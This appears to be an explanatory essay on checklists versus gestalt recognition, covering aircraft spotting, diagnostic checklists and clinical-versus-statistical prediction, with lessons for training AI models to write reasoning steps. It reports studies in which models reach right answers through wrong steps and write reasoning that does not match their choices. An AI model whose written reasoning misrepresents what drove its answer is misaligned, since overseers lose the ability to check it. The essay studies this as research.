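# Checklists and expert recognition: lessons for supervising AI reasoning

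## Two ways to recognise something, and how AI systems learn to show their steps

People who identify things by sight, such as air-defence soldiers, birdwatchers, radiologists and dermatologists, can recognise the whole thing at once, as one recognises a friend across a street, or examine its parts in order and work out what it is. Teachers in all these fields have turned the part-by-part method into written routines, and have argued about whether experts work that way and whether beginners should. Developers of AI systems now face a related choice between training a model to write out an expert's steps before it answers and training it to answer directly.

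Suppose two observers are shown a training card with silhouettes of the F-16, a small American fighter, from below, the front and the side. One glances at the card and says "F-16", but can explain little about how she knew. The other starts with the wings, which are triangular and sit halfway up the body. He then finds one engine, with an oval air intake under the belly. The body is long and slender, with a pointed nose and a bubble canopy. After seeing that the tail has a single swept-back fin, he also says "F-16". He learned this order from the U.S. Army's *Visual Aircraft Recognition* (2017), a training circular that describes each aircraft under the headings wings, engines, fuselage and tail.

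He followed a *procedure*, a fixed, written sequence of things to look at and ways to combine them into an answer. His procedure is also a *checklist*, because it consists of named items and he has to inspect each one. Dermatologists have a well-known checklist for melanoma, the ABCD guidelines, which *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* lists as asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation and a diameter above six millimetres. Other procedures look less like a list. Ought, which develops an AI research assistant, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help. This person clarifies the question, searches for papers, discards every study that fails a set of tests and summarises the rest. If no studies remain, the person relaxes the question and searches again.

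Some items on a checklist are more useful than others. The Army entries for the F-16 and the F/A-18, a similar-looking fighter, both include a bubble canopy, so observers can't use it to tell the two apart. They can use the tail instead, because the F/A-18 has two fins and the F-16 has one. A *distinguishing feature* is one that separates a class from the classes people most easily confuse with it.

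The observer who answered at a glance used *gestalt recognition*, which means she named the thing from its overall appearance without first listing its features. Her visual system may well have picked up the intake and the fin anyway. *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* (Shen, Mack and Palmeri, 2014) reports an online test in which 23 bird experts confirmed or rejected labels for pictures. The experts judged a species label as fast as they judged the label "bird". They had no special expertise in dogs, and they took longer to judge breed labels than the label "dog". Answering as fast as they did with birds leaves little time to go through a list, but individual features may still have played a part. *Cognitive Robustness in Dermatopathology* similarly reports that experienced specialists who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples recognise a pattern before they name its features.

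Teachers have often mixed the two methods. *Aircraft recognition lesson*, a wartime plan for training air gunners, has the instructor go through the nose, engines, wings, fuselage and tail, then give a "general impression" in a few words. Defence Training's *Aircraft Recognition*, a booklet from the same war, says the British Hurricane "looks hump-backed" from the side, which is hard to assign to any one part of the aircraft. Both methods depend on *exemplars*, the labelled examples learners see in training.

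### Counting right and wrong answers

An overseer can count how often an observer's answers are right, however the observer works. For a yes-or-no question, this takes both *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the observer calls positive, and *specificity*, the share of non-cases that the observer calls negative. Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, illustrates them with a blood-sugar test that earlier researchers had tried on 70 people with diabetes and 510 presumably healthy people.

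| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 56 | 49 |
| Test negative | 14 | 461 |
| Total | 70 | 510 |

The test correctly identified 56 of the 70 diabetics (80% sensitivity) and 461 of the 510 healthy people (90.4% specificity). An overseer needs both figures, because an observer who labels every case positive has 100% sensitivity and zero specificity.

Even together they do not determine how far to trust a single positive result, because that also depends on how common the condition is. Albert calculates that if 6% of a population has diabetes, a positive result is correct only 34.7% of the time. Among a thousand people from that population, the test would detect 48 of the 60 diabetics and wrongly flag about 90 of the 940 others. The same arithmetic applies when a soldier has to decide whether an aircraft is hostile and most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

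### How a language model learns to write out steps

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large number of adjustable values that developers first set by training the model on an enormous amount of text.

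*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on example outputs. Each example pairs an input x, such as a maths problem, with a target text made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make each target token more probable given the problem and the tokens before it, by raising the sum, over all positions t, of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, fine-tuned a model this way at DeepMind on 7,118 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. They stopped after 70 updates, a little more than two passes through the set, because the model's predictions on problems outside the training set had begun to worsen.

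If the target is only "12", the model learns to answer directly. If the target is a whole worked solution, the model learns to produce a *chain of thought*, the text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Procedure-imitating fine-tuning* uses targets that write out an expert's steps as well as the answer. For a model that accepts images, the target for the F-16 card would be a line each on wings, engines, fuselage and tail, followed by the name. The sum above measures only resemblance to the target text, and it counts a token in the middle of a step as much as a token of the answer. It doesn't measure whether the model used those lines to reach the name.

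In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer, while *process supervision* also scores each intermediate step. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks uses the final answer alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

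Step scores are expensive. To get them, Uesato and colleagues had people read solutions that the model had written and mark the first major mistake in each. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every step from there on as incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that anyone can read the steps, but they lack labels for whether each one is right. A developer can also pay to label only some of the steps, such as every fifth one.

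Uesato and colleagues also class fine-tuning on worked solutions as process-based, because the target contains every step. However, this method shows the model good steps that somebody else wrote, while scoring the model's own steps addresses the mistakes it tends to make. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that outcome supervision, in which a model was trained to judge whether whole solutions were correct, could also make it better at finding faulty steps. This held for a model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging whole solutions and later became worse at judging steps.

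### Three aims that can come apart

Someone who oversees a trainee or a model may want a procedure for any of three reasons: it may produce more correct answers, produce steps that the overseer can check, or help with cases unlike the training examples. A procedure can have one of these benefits without the others, though people tend to argue for procedures as if the three always came together.

The Army circular's entry for the F-35, a newer American fighter, mistakenly repeats the F/A-18 entry word for word under all four headings, including "two turbofans". The F-35 has one engine, as the U.S. Air Force's *F-35A Lightning II* fact sheet confirms. Suppose a soldier who has studied only the F-35 entry sees an F/A-18. The wings, engines, fuselage and tail all match the entry, so he reports an F-35. An instructor who checks his observations will find that each is true, even though his answer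 is wrong. If the same soldier sees a real F-35, he should reject it at the second heading, engines.

This procedure has steps that can be checked, but it gives bad answers. Being able to check the steps is still useful, because an instructor who reads the soldier's notes can trace the error to a faulty page and correct it. If an observer simply "saw an F-35", the instructor would have no steps to examine.

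Correct answers on familiar material can also hide a weakness on anything new. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.80* (2006), an earlier manual on the same subject, warns instructors against slides that show telltale backgrounds, cloud patterns or insignia, because soldiers may learn to recognise the slide instead of the aircraft. A soldier who did this would fail outdoors despite a perfect classroom score.

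Uesato and colleagues measured all three aims in one set of models. They fine-tuned one model on the worked solutions. They trained a second using only final answers. They gave it five worked examples in its prompt, had it generate many solutions, and then trained it on those that ended in the right number. The two models had similar error rates on final answers, at 22.3% for the model that imitated worked solutions and 23.5% for the model trained on final answers.

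The two models' final answers were about equally accurate, but their steps differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the other model's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The figures were 4.8% and 7.9% when both raters had to object, and 18.0% and 31.7% when one objection was enough. On unfamiliar problems from a different collection, every model in the study got between 60% and 70% wrong, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference. These error rates are specific to models from 2022, so the comparison between types of supervision matters more here than the rates.

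In one of their examples, the model reaches the right answer through a wrong step. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get 12, which is correct. The researchers chose this solution because it was bad, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

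More recent work finds a much larger gap. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained language models to choose chess moves. They first fine-tuned the models on 10,000 written analyses that estimate each candidate move's chance of winning and then name the best. After this stage, one of their models wrote orderly analyses and chose the move its own estimates favoured in 97.8% of positions, but it found the best move in only 21.5%. Reinforcement learning on the moves alone raised accuracy to 54.1%, but the model's choice then matched its estimates in only 31.2% of positions. When the researchers scored the steps as well, consistency rose to 98.5%, with accuracy at 54.5%. This suggests that training can achieve both accuracy and consistency, at least in a game where a chess engine can check every claim.

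An overseer can check whether a written step is true, as the instructor did with the soldier's observations, but this doesn't establish whether the step had anything to do with the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written steps reflect what determined the answer. A model could write four accurate lines about an aircraft after settling on its name in some other way. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and that the written steps need not represent it. *Monitorability* is a related property, the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can detect or predict the model's behaviour.

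### From human trainees to models

Most experience with recognition procedures comes from people, who learn differently from AI models. *A Brief History of Aircraft Identification Training* (Vicory, 1968) describes a course in which Army trainees learned sixteen aircraft over sixteen fifty-minute sessions. They compared similar aircraft side by side and described the differences aloud. In practice rounds they wrote down a name and saw the correct one within seconds, and the class moved on to a new set only when it averaged 80% correct. The DeepMind model was fine-tuned by passing a little more than twice over thousands of finished solutions, with no such exchange. It had already been trained on far more text than any person could read.

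The evidence from humans also has gaps. Shen and colleagues point out that studies of real experts cannot establish cause, because researchers cannot control how the experts were trained. Laboratory studies can randomly assign beginners to different kinds of training, but they have to use a few weeks of practice as a substitute for years. Models are easier to study in this respect, because a developer can train two copies from the same starting point, vary only the written steps, and test both on the same cases.

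Findings about people are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test on models, because the same instruction can affect people and models differently. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* reports that students who diagnosed an X-ray first and listed its features afterwards did better than students who listed the features first. A developer could copy this by placing the answer before the steps in the training examples. But a student who answers first may already have noticed the features she lists later. A language model writes from left to right, so steps written after the answer cannot have helped it choose that answer and would only be commentary on it.

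## Deciding whether a fixed procedure should replace expert judgment

A procedure takes time to write and teach, and an expert who works by gestalt recognition may do better without it. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1920s, usually as "clinical versus statistical prediction". In clinical prediction, a person forms an opinion from the facts of a case. In statistical prediction, someone enters the facts into a formula, which always gives the same output for the same input. Most of the studies are about forecasting how people will fare, so they apply only indirectly to identifying aircraft and birds by sight.

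### The case for rules

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, which the count never did.

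Extra information didn't necessarily help the experts. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

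Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of formulas with clinicians in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, by Grove and Meehl's later count. Grove then collected 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Formulas did clearly better in 64, clinicians did clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. A clear difference was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favour, because formulas usually cost less. That argument is weaker for a recognition checklist, since a trained person still has to look at every feature.

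Many of these formulas depended on records of how earlier cases had turned out. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tried deriving formulas from experts' judgments instead, for situations where no such records exist. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the 11 weights that made the weighted sum of the scores match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, so each formula reflected only how one psychologist rated patients.

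Goldberg then compared the psychologists and their copies with the actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average copy 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 copies did better than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built the copies from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the copies still did better in 72% of the comparisons. He attributes the gain to the copies' consistency, since people get tired, bored and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days.

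Even in this study, other methods did better than copying an expert. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, beating the typical copy because averaging also cancels out individual lapses. A simple formula based on the test's known relationship to diagnosis scored 0.44, so it makes sense to use outcomes when they are available.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of whether the copies' accuracy depended on the experts' particular weights. Dawes and a colleague made 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks, choosing the weights at random but making sure that every feature counted in the right direction. They also tried putting the features on a common scale and giving them all the same weight. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

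| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
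| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The random formulas did about as well as the copies overall, and equal weights beat the copies in every row. (The committee's 0.19 is uncertain because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students.) Dawes explains that different weighted sums of the same features tend to agree. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The experts contributed mostly by choosing the features and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Someone writing a procedure should therefore worry more about which items to include than about their exact weights.

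One of Dawes's examples is closer to visual recognition. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and recorded features of each. They then rated overall severity, but their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A regression formula that combined their recorded features did predict survival. The formula had the advantage of using the survival times, but the result still suggests that the doctors could identify the relevant features and had trouble combining them.

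### What a copied rule keeps and loses

A copy of an expert can also do worse than the expert. The *lens model equation*, which psychologists developed in the 1960s and Goldberg used in his study, shows when this happens. It applies when both the truth and the judgments are numbers, including yes-or-no answers scored as 1 and 0:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

An expert might rate how likely each aircraft in a series is to be an F-16, while an assistant records a fixed list of features for each one.

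- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
- Rₑ (e for environment) is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of the listed features that best predicts it. It is high if the listed features nearly settle the answer.
- Rₛ (s for subject) is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the weighted sum of the listed features that best predicts those ratings. Researchers often read it as the expert's consistency.
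- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the expert weights the features in the way that best fits the truth.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the part of the truth that the first sum misses and the part of the ratings that the second sum misses. It is above zero if the expert picks up something valid that the weighted list doesn't capture.

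The first term is the accuracy that comes from the weighted features, and the second is the accuracy that comes from everything else. The square roots measure how much the weighted features leave unexplained. A copy applies the expert's weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the copy's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

Suppose that G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.7. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. If C is zero, that is the expert's total, and the copy does better with 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Suppose instead that C is 0.5, perhaps because the expert notices how the aircraft moves, which isn't on the list. The second term is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.286, which raises the expert's total to 0.66, above the copy's 0.54. With these values of G, Rₑ and Rₛ, the two are equal when C is about 0.28.

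A rule copied from an expert's ratings gains accuracy by removing the expert's inconsistency and loses accuracy by omitting any of the expert's valid knowledge. It also keeps the expert's mistakes, including any that a whole profession shares. Rₛ measures how closely the expert's ratings fit the weighted list, but an overseer can't tell from it alone whether the gain will exceed the loss. A poor fit may mean that the expert is erratic or is using something better than the list.

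*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. The average judge scored 0.55, copies would have scored 0.64, and C averaged only 0.05. However, C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the features themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth think that judges in the first group were using information that researchers had left out of their models. Recognition belongs in the first group, because a birdwatcher, for example, has to find and assess a bird's features. The general advantage of copies is therefore a less safe guide for recognition.

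In one of Goldberg's seven groups of patients, the psychologists did better than their copies, averaging 0.20 against 0.13. This group had the highest C of the seven, at 0.19, and the lowest G, at 0.24.

A positive C may come from a feature that nobody listed, or from using listed features in a way that a weighted sum can't express, such as treating a single tail fin as informative only on aircraft with one engine. A longer procedure could include either kind of knowledge, so a positive C doesn't mean that the missing knowledge is impossible to write down.

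### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually after considering only one option. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and long practice with rapid, clear feedback. An experienced commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a single stock can't, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

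An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions are met, because mistaken intuitions can feel as convincing as correct ones. Skill at one task also may not carry over to a related one. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and made his predictions come true.

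These conditions help explain why the studies of formulas found so strongly against experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and admissions officers. The second group closely resembles the people Meehl, Goldberg and Dawes wrote about, while several in the first group judge things they can look at. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people do worse than formulas where the available cues are weak, which is a narrower claim than that people are bad at judgment. They add that machines also do better where cues are extremely reliable, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

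Rₑ measures only how well the *listed* features predict the answer, so it can be low even in a regular environment. A bird might be easy to identify from its whole appearance but hard to identify from the six features on a beginner's card. Rₑ would then be low, C could be high, and an expert could easily identify the bird more accurately than the card. If the card contained everything necessary, Rₑ would be close to 1, and an expert could add almost nothing.

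Experts often can't name their cues when first asked. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't say how. By asking about specific incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist adapted from adult medicine would have been wrong about those signs. The researchers later turned the nurses' cues into a training programme. Asking about specific incidents matters because people don't reliably explain their own decisions. A procedure that an expert writes from memory may therefore be a worse copy of the expert's judgment than Goldberg's copies, which were based on the psychologists' actual judgments.

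### Checklists that remind doctors of diagnoses

A checklist can also serve as a reminder while leaving the decision to the expert. Surgical teams use checklists this way with great success, but a brief from AHRQ, the U.S. agency for healthcare research, calls the evidence for diagnostic checklists "thin". The brief notes that successful checklists list very specific tasks, such as washing hands or confirming a patient's identity, and prevent failures of attention or memory. A diagnosis can fail even when the doctor carries out every step correctly, because the right disease may never come to mind.

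In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a checklist omits the correct diagnosis. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same with a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group that the correct diagnosis might be missing.

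| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down possibilities | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than with no list, but this difference could easily be chance, since only 29 students used the lists and the plausible range for the 43% runs from 32% to 53%. There is better evidence that students with an incomplete list felt surer of their answers than students with no list. They also took longer and were no more accurate.

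Despite the gap, students included the missing diagnosis among the possibilities they wrote down in 66% of cases, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. Many thought of the right answer but then chose something else. The students were beginners and the cases were typical examples of each disease, so experienced doctors with unusual patients might respond differently.

Results across the wider field are mixed. In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (2022), Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed 25 checklists for diagnosis in general, excluding those for a single disease such as melanoma. Of the 14 studies that measured the effect on errors, seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Only two of the six randomised trials found a significant improvement. In one of those two, participants reading heart tracings corrected 27% of their errors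 with a checklist and 4% without.

Checklists that set out tasks, such as measuring each interval on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Checklists aimed at the doctor's thinking, such as those that list diagnoses or warn about biases, reduced errors in four of ten. This fits AHRQ's explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from these counts. Three of the five successes came from the same heart-tracing checklist, which failed in a fourth study, and some checklists count in both groups. Al-Khafaji and colleagues also note that most of the tests took place outside ordinary clinical work.

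### Questions to ask before writing a procedure

One consideration is whether experts can name the features they rely on. If they can't, interviews about particular cases may help, as they did with the nurses. A useful test is to have someone score the listed features on cases with known answers, combine the scores, and compare the result with the experts' accuracy. Further interviews can then focus on the cases that the experts got right and the list got wrong. If the experts are still more accurate after several rounds, the procedure may work better as a teaching aid or a second check than as a replacement.

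**Do people read the features consistently?** Goldberg's formulas used questionnaire scores, which were the same each time they were read. A soldier has to judge by eye whether an aircraft's wings sit halfway up its body. If two soldiers disagree about that, or one soldier changes his mind the next day, the procedure has only moved the inconsistency from the final judgment to the individual features. Showing at least two people the same pictures twice would reveal this before anybody spends time choosing weights.

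We have more reason to trust experts' intuition when they have had years of prompt feedback on whether they were right. The Army trainees in Vicory's account saw the correct name within seconds, which is close to what Kahneman and Klein ask for. Records of right and wrong answers also let us test a procedure against the experts. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the experts or the procedure are any good. A reasonable fallback is then to average several experts' judgments or give equal weight to the features they agree on.

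**How common are the cases the list omits?** Kämmer and colleagues' averages suggest that if a list contains the correct diagnosis in a share p of cases, its users should be right in roughly 0.75p + 0.43(1 − p) of them. This exceeds the 0.49 for students without a list once p is above about 0.19. Even if accuracy on omitted cases were as low as 0.32, the list would improve overall accuracy once p was above about 0.40. Most sensible lists would pass this test easily, but it treats all errors as equally bad, and a list of common diseases may leave out rare and dangerous ones. People who use a list that is nearly always complete may also become less willing to look beyond it than students who had been warned about gaps. A complete list may also become incomplete, for example when new aircraft enter service. A final item that allows the answer "none of these" would at least let the user report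 the problem.

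## Choosing and teaching distinguishing features: aircraft recognition

Dawes found that a formula depends more on which features it includes than on their exact weights, so writing a checklist starts with choosing the items. Armies and air forces have worked on this problem since 1940, when Britain expected an invasion from the air and began training soldiers and civilian "spotters" to name aircraft on sight. Students in the early courses tried to memorize each aircraft's name along with pictures and silhouettes, which usually showed it from below, the front and the side. Because many aircraft look alike, students needed details, so instructors borrowed terms from aircraft designers and put them in a fixed order of wings, engines, fuselage and tail. They called this the *WEFT system*, after the initials. The Army circular that describes the F-16 still uses those four headings.

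Gibson (1947) criticised WEFT in detail in *Motion Picture Testing and Research*. He was a psychologist whose unit ran experiments on recognition classes for the U.S. Army Air Forces during the war. He complained that WEFT drew attention to named features, such as a taper or a sweep, and away from aspects of shape that are just as visible but hard to put into words. Many of the named features also failed to distinguish an aircraft from similar ones. Students tended to learn a list of words, which might not call up a picture of the aircraft, and they got little practice in recognising aircraft.

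Only the first of these faults is inherent in checklists, because a written list always omits what nobody can name. To correct the others, an author can replace uninformative items with distinguishing features, and an instructor can add practice. During the war, however, some instructors came to treat any analysis of features as "wefting" and tried to avoid it.

### Renshaw's flashes

Their inspiration was Samuel Renshaw of Ohio State University, who opened a school for recognition instructors in 1942. Renshaw projected each aircraft for a fraction of a second and shortened the exposure as students improved, down to 1/75 of a second or less. He believed that a brief exposure forces students to see the "total form" of an aircraft, while a longer look lets them break it into parts and be misled by parts that several aircraft share. In effect, he was trying to teach gestalt recognition directly.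 Nearly everyone could learn to name aircraft at these speeds. This impressed officials, and the Navy and the Army Air Forces both adopted the method.

People can learn to recognise aircraft from brief flashes. To test whether flashes are also a good way to teach recognition, Gibson's unit compared three groups of about 160 students over a thirty-hour course. One group saw every slide for a full second, another saw most slides for 1/10 of a second, and the third saw them for progressively shorter times, down to 1/50 of a second. All three groups had the same amount of drill, and each of the four instructors taught one class in every group. On a final test that used film of aircraft in flight, the groups' scores differed by no more than chance would explain.

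The students also took a slide examination at all three speeds. Fast training helped in only one comparison. When slides appeared for 1/50 of a second, students who had trained at that speed scored higher than those who had trained at one second, so fast training seems to have taught students to cope with brief exposures. Every group scored highest when the slides stayed up for a full second.

Renshaw's students also practised reading rows of digits and estimating numbers of aircraft from brief flashes, which he expected to improve their vision generally. Gibson's unit gave about a hundred cadets this training for a quarter of their class time over ten hours, while a similar group heard lectures on topics such as the organisation of the air forces. The trained cadets became better at reading digits, but no better at recognising aircraft. Students have to practise with the things they will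 need to recognise.

The emphasis on speed also suited combat poorly. Renshaw's supporters assumed that a gunner would have only an instant to decide, but in practice gunners fired at any fighter that pointed its nose at them, whatever its shape. Recognition was useful earlier, while the aircraft was still out of range at more than 1,000 yards, when the gunner usually had time to look. Accuracy at a distance would have been a better aim for the course.

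### Naming features or teaching the whole shape

Even instructors who disapproved of "wefting" found it hard to talk about aircraft without mentioning features. To test whether teaching features helped, Gibson divided six classes of about thirty cadets into two groups with similar scores on an initial test. Both groups learned the same forty aircraft over thirty hours, with the same slides shown for 1/10 of a second and the same amount of review. In one group, the instructors pointed out a standard set of features for each aircraft. In the other, they never mentioned wings, nose or tail, and encouraged the cadets to learn the overall form.

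On a final examination of 45 slides, the cadets taught features averaged 41.2 correct and those taught total form averaged 40.0. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance once or twice in a hundred experiments. Gibson called this borderline, though many researchers today would call it significant. The feature group was again slightly ahead on the film test, but chance would produce a gap that large about 14 times in a hundred.

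So the advantage was small at best, though the experiment may have understated it. Both groups got about nine in ten slides right, which left little room for a difference, and nobody could stop the total-form cadets from reading manuals that described the features. The instructors also hadn't chosen the features mainly for how well they distinguished similar aircraft.

Cadets in the total-form group kept asking how to tell similar aircraft apart, such as the C-46 and the C-47, both twin-engined transports. The instructors showed the two on the screen together, but the cadets still wanted someone to describe the difference in words. Otherwise, they had little interest in features. Gibson concluded that instructors had probably wasted much of their time on unimportant features and should have spent it on distinguishing ones.

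Vicory later cited this experiment in favour of WEFT, and reported that the British psychologist Mary Allan thought it showed a slight advantage for WEFT over Renshaw's system. The experiment can't quite support that conclusion, because it compared two ways of introducing an aircraft before both groups did the same drill with flashes.

In another of the wartime studies, 196 students drew eight aircraft from memory, each from three angles, at the end of their course. Raters counted how many of each aircraft's characteristic features appeared in the drawings. This count correlated at 0.61 with the students' course grades. Drawing skill correlated at only 0.37 with grades, and this fell to 0.07 once Gibson controlled for the feature count. He also had assistants average the drawings of each aircraft into a composite. The composites often exaggerated the features that instructors had described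 in class, such as the "beer-bottle" fuselage of the P-47, an American fighter.

Gibson took this as evidence that named features had shaped the students' mental pictures, even though the instructors had offered the features only as tips. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group that hadn't heard the descriptions. The P-47's fuselage may be its most striking feature, in which case the instructors and the students could have noticed it independently.

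### Showing similar aircraft together

Forty aircraft make 780 pairs, too many to discuss one by one, and most pairs are easy to tell apart. Gibson therefore proposed a course that taught similar aircraft together. His outline divided the forty aircraft into seven lessons, first by the number of engines and then by the tail or nose, so that only 103 of the pairs fell within the same lesson. The lesson on four-engined aircraft had two with a single tail fin, the B-17 and the C-54, and three with twin fins, the Lancaster, the Halifax and the B-24. The outline gave a feature or two for telling each aircraft from the others in its small set. For example, the B-17 has a large fin and the C-54 a small, narrow one.

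Unlike WEFT, the outline used only a few features, chosen to contrast one aircraft with another. Gibson meant the verbal rules to get students past their early confusions sooner, so that they could spend more time practising on whole aircraft. He did not expect students to run through the outline each time they saw an aircraft, and it would sometimes have failed, because the chosen feature may not be visible from a given angle. Someone who learned this way might use a checklist only as a beginner and later recognise aircraft at a glance.

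He tried the outline on a small informal class and thought it very successful, but for administrative reasons he couldn't arrange an experiment to compare it with the ordinary course. The closest he came was an experiment on the order of teaching. Some classes studied two similar aircraft in the same hour, such as the Spitfire and the Hurricane, while others studied two dissimilar ones. After 26 hours, the classes taught similar pairs averaged 36.2 out of 45 slides and the others 35.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The film test also showed no reliable difference. The results gave little support to the instructors who had feared that teaching similar aircraft together would confuse students, or to those who had expected it to help.

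The strongest evidence for comparison comes from a laboratory experiment twenty years later. In *An Evaluation of Various Tachistoscopic and WEFT Techniques in Aircraft Recognition* (1965), Gavurin tested 56 psychology students in New York, one at a time. (A tachistoscope shows an image very briefly.) Each student learned to give the right number or letter for each of eight foreign aircraft. In each trial, the student went through all eight and received the correct answer after each response. The student finished after getting all eight right in one trial.

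| Method | Students | Mean trials needed | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes of 14 milliseconds only | 8 | 37.0 | 163.9 |
| Flashes of 75 milliseconds only | 11 | 33.4 | 118.7 |
| Picture left up until the student answered | 10 | 16.9 | 56.0 |
| 14-millisecond flashes, at first with a chart of all eight to consult | 9 | 20.9 | 54.0 |
| Ten minutes studying features, one aircraft at a time, then 14-millisecond flashes | 9 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
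| Ten minutes studying features, all eight side by side, then 14-millisecond flashes | 9 | 7.3 | 14.4 |

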